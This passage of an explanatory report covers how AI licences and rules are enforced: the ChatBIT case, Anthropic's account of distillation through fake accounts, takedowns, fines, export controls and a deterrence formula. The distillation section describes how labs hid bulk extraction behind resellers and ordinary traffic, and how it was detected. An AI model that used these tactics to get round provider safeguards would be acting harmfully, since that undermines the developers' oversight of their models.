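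In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get round the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI service. A judge quickly let it seize a website at the centre of the scheme. But Microsoft relied mainly on laws against computer intrusion and similar wrongs, and the group had entered servers that Microsoft controlled, whereas someone who downloads public weights doesn't need to break into anything.

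### Military use of Llama

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers in China had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. Two of the three institutions behind the work belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces. The researchers had trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and intended it to gather intelligence and support operational decisions.

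Llama's terms prohibited military use and espionage. Meta said that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop it. The researchers already had the weights and needed nothing further from Meta, such as updates or computing power. Meta could not realistically expect a Chinese court to order the country's own military researchers to stop. Within days, Meta announced an exception to the ban on military use for American national security agencies and their contractors.

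ChatBIT probably gave China's military little that it could not have got elsewhere, because its base model was small and already out of date. The case is better evidence about enforcement than about danger. Outsiders learned of the breach because the researchers published a paper on it, and the licence had no effect even though it clearly prohibited this use and the researchers had publicly admitted it.

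### Training on Claude's answers

A developer has more control over a closed model than over an open one, because every user has to go through its servers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fake accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. It counted about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

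| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, tool use and computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies had gone through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the training requests with ordinary traffic. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and other request data, and some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

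None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Moonshot later denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's gains and credited changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). After American officials threatened sanctions in July, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge as lacking evidence and legal backing in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

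Anthropic's account is detailed, but only Anthropic can inspect the logs behind it. The logs are better evidence of who sent the requests than of how much the answers improved a particular model. Even if Moonshot sent millions of prompts, most of Kimi K3's gains could have come from Moonshot's own work.

Anthropic announced technical measures but no lawsuit. It built tools to recognise suspicious patterns, shared its findings with other labs and cloud providers, tightened identity checks and worked on making Claude's answers less useful for training. A lawsuit would have been harder to bring against a lab that bought access through a reseller, because a lab that never opened an account could argue that it never accepted Anthropic's terms. A lawsuit might also have revealed to the defendants how Anthropic detects them.

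The attempts continued, with nearly 200 million suspect exchanges disclosed in September, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would probably affect some Chinese labs soon, because they rely on it for post-training between major releases. If so, blocking accounts has done more than any licence term, but it works only for models that stay on the developer's servers.

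### Takedowns

A developer that has released open weights can ask a hosting site to remove a copy. Under American copyright law, a site that promptly removes material after a valid notice is protected from liability for what its users uploaded. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the site then normally restores the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant has sued. The procedure covers only copyright, so a developer with a doubtful copyright claim to its weights may have to defend that claim in court. Sites can also remove copies under their own rules, whether or not copyright protects the weights.

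Removal does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and another user's mirror took its place. The mirror was lawful because the licence allowed redistribution. Takedowns probably work better for very large models, because few people can store and share a model the size of Kimi K3, and casual users may give up if the main sites do not carry it. They would not stop Lab X, which would have made its own copy on the first day.

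### Fines for breaking disclosure laws

Regulators don't need to own anything in a model before they can act. The penalties in the three main laws differ greatly:

| Law | Who can act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
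| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The Commission can also fine a provider that refuses to hand over information or to let officials evaluate its model. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. New York's legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, but cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million when it amended the Act.

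SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report serious incidents, but its penalties apply only to large ones. Large developers can be fined for breaking their own safety frameworks, which gives them a reason to word those frameworks loosely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring them only when a model combined strong cyber skills with the ability to work alone for long periods.

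None of these penalties has much of a track record. By December 2026, the Commission had held its power to fine model providers for four months, California's law had been in effect for eleven months, and New York's had not yet taken effect.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

The American government moved much faster when it used export controls. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for 19 days. Officials did not have to prove in court that Anthropic had broken a licence or failed to make a required disclosure.

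Export law gives the department unusual power. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the rules under which courts normally review government agencies. A company that wilfully breaks the controls faces criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the people responsible face up to 20 years in prison. The controls can also cover some internal deployment, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export.

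The same features make the power easy to misuse. A company has little chance to challenge a mistaken order before it loses customers, and outsiders can't judge the decision if the government withholds its reasons. Export controls would also have been much less useful against an open model, because they generally do not cover technology that its owner has already published. In June, officials knew which models to restrict because Anthropic was offering them to the public.

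### When a penalty deters

A company that thinks only about money will obey a rule if

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that it is caught and made to pay, *F* is what it then loses, and *G* is what it gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose a licence requires Lab X to share its derivative model, but the lab can earn an extra €10 million a year for two years by keeping it closed, so *G* is €20 million. After the model has become obsolete, a court awards €1 million, slightly more than Entr'Ouvert won. Lab X comes out ahead even if it was certain to lose the case.

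An early injunction helps but is not enough. If a judge stopped the sales after six months, Lab X would lose the remaining €15 million and pay the €1 million award, but it would still keep €4 million. A court could take all of Lab X's profit, but then *F* would only equal *G*, and Lab X would still gain on average if it had any chance of not being caught. If the chance of being caught were 10%, the penalty would have to exceed €200 million to deter Lab X.

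A fine based on turnover can reach that level for a large company. The table uses the AI Act's maximum fines:

| Worldwide turnover | Gain from hiding the model | Maximum fine | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €20 million | €15 million | No chance is high enough |
| €10 billion | €20 million | €300 million | More than 6.7% |
| €10 billion | €500 million | €300 million | No chance is high enough |

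The second case looks promising, but it depends on somebody reporting the model. If 30 people know about it, the chance of a report is 26% on the earlier assumptions about whistleblowers. Suppose half of all reports lead to the maximum fine. The expected fine is then about €39 million, enough to deter a gain of €20 million. If only ten people know, it falls to about €14 million, which is not enough. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum, and a fine of €30 million would require a 67% chance of punishment to deter the same gain.

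California's penalty is much weaker by this measure. If the chance of punishment is 10%, a fine of $1 million deters only gains below $100,000, though a developer may commit several violations at once. The formula leaves out things executives care about, such as prison, embarrassment and the time a case takes. It also assumes they judge the odds correctly, but people who start secret projects are probably more confident than most that nobody will find out.

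### Who the penalties miss

A foreign state has little to fear from *F*. Governments are largely immune from suit in each other's courts, and a military laboratory has no revenue from which a regulator could take a share. Meta would have faced both problems if it had sued over ChatBIT.

A company can't lose more than it owns. If Lab X is a start-up with €2 million left, a €15 million fine costs it €2 million and its owners can walk away, as Westinghouse Digital's case suggests. A legislature could require developers to hold insurance or deposit money before a large training run, so that collecting the fine would not depend on what the company had left. But a lab that hides the run would avoid this requirement too.

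Some harm happens before any judge can act. A lead over public models may last only months, while Vizio's case has lasted more than five years and Orange's lasted 13 years. Damages may compensate a software company for lost licence fees, but they do little for people harmed by a pathogen or an attack on a power grid. The threat of punishment can still deter people, but only those who expect to be around to suffer it and who value the prize at less than the penalty. If Lab X's directors think a lead in AI is worth €10 billion, a fine of €300 million will not deter them.

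### Companies with something to lose

Large companies nevertheless comply with many rules that are rarely enforced. Verizon settled a dispute over a free utility program. Cursor admitted within hours that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, and Anthropic withdrew its models when the government told it to. Such companies have lawyers, staff who leak information and customers who ask awkward questions, and a public dispute can cost them more than the fine.

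This is good evidence that licences and disclosure laws can govern ordinary business, but weaker evidence that they would work for dangerous secrets, because those bound by the rules usually had little to gain by breaking them. A manufacturer loses almost nothing by publishing the source of BusyBox, so even a slight risk of a lawsuit is enough to make it comply. A lab with a large private lead would give up much more by complying.

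Regulators can also reach companies that do not comply through those that do. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. The rule binds the data centres' operators, many of which want to keep buying American chips. Operators already serving such customers may need permission to continue after 17 February 2027.

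VOA reports that a person familiar with Moonshot's operations expected the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. No licence suit has had nearly as large an effect on a foreign lab. But the rule slows all of those companies' work, safe or dangerous, and further training on public weights needs much less computing power than building a flagship model. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, and DeepSeek are also working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips.
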